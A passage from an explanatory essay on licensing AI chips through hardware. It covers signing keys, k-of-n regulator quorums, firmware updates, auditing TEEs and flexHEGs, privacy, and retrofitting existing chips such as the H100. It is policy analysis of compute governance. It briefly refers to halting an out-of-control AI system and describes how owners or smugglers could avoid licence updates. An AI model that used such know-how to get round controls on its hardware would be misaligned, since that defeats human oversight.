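The issuer's signing key is a larger risk. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop permanently when their allowances ran out. The issuer therefore needs backups in several places, but each backup is another target for thieves, and a thief with the key could sign unlimited licences. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from either loss or theft.

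### The issuer's power over other people's machines

Whoever signs the licences can switch off machines that belong to others. A company that issues them could use this power against a bank in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, even if the bank was in the right. A government could order an issuer in its territory to stop renewing licences for a hospital or an army abroad. Tegmark and Omohundro list the power to halt everything as a benefit, and it would be one if an AI system were out of control, but the mechanism works the same way whatever the issuer's motive.

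struct (2024), a technical blog, compares the RAND and CNAS proposals to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that restricts what buyers can do with films and software they have paid for. The comparison is fair as far as the mechanism goes. It has less force for the bank, which is renting a model and has agreed to an end date, than for someone who has bought a chip outright and later learns that it needs a regulator's approval to run.

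One reply is to divide the power. Petrie (2024) suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, and says chip makers should probably not decide on licences because of their conflicts of interest. Petrie and colleagues would allow control by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. But a quorum that makes licences harder to forge can make them easier to block. If k of n regulators must sign, then

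n − k + 1

of them can stop a licence by refusing. With five regulators and three required signatures, three must refuse to block it. If the rules require four signatures, a thief needs one more key, but any two regulators can switch off the machines. If all five must sign, each has a veto.

Advance licences also protect the owner. If the bank always holds enough licences for 60 days, it has two months to go to court or find another supplier. But this stockpile also weakens the issuer's control, so the parties have to agree on its size. The issuer of a dangerous model would want the stockpile to last only hours, while a hospital would want it to last months.

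Someone who can update a chip's rules has more power than someone who can only refuse a licence. If a flexHEG must install new firmware every three months, whoever signs the firmware can add restrictions that did not exist when the owner bought the chip. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that all parties can inspect it, but inspecting the design does not show that the chip in the bank's server matches it. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) regards the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with using TEEs in this way. Petrie (2025) proposes taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips, which could reveal a change made to a whole batch but could easily miss one made to a few chips.

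Privacy is less of a problem for a simple licence. The issuer needs the chip's identity, and CNAS argues that licences require neither secret monitoring nor back doors. But if the bank requests a new licence for each chip every 12 days, the issuer learns that the bank's chips are running almost constantly. Petrie's application form could also include the owner, location and purpose.

More detailed rules require more information. For example, a chip that limits only large training runs has to recognise them. A flexHEG would do this inside its enclosure and report only a conclusion, such as that training stayed below an agreed limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists adequate protection for owners' data and intellectual property as an open challenge.

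### Chips without the feature

A lock built into new chips does not restrict chips already in use. Petrie (2024) proposes adding offline licences to some existing chips through a firmware update, and estimates that a basic version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one would take six. NVIDIA's public documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary features, including protection against reinstalling old firmware.

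The owner still has to install the update, and an owner who plans to break the rules has good reason not to. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. That would persuade a cloud company that buys new hardware every year, but not a smuggler who has no warranty. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofitted hardware, which someone would have to attach to each machine.

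Old chips matter less for training than for running stolen weights. Training the largest new models takes huge numbers of fast processors, which developers soon replace. But the bank, or whoever took the copy, needs only two H100s to run the company's 70-billion-parameter model, and two made before any licence requirement will still be able to run it for as long as they work.
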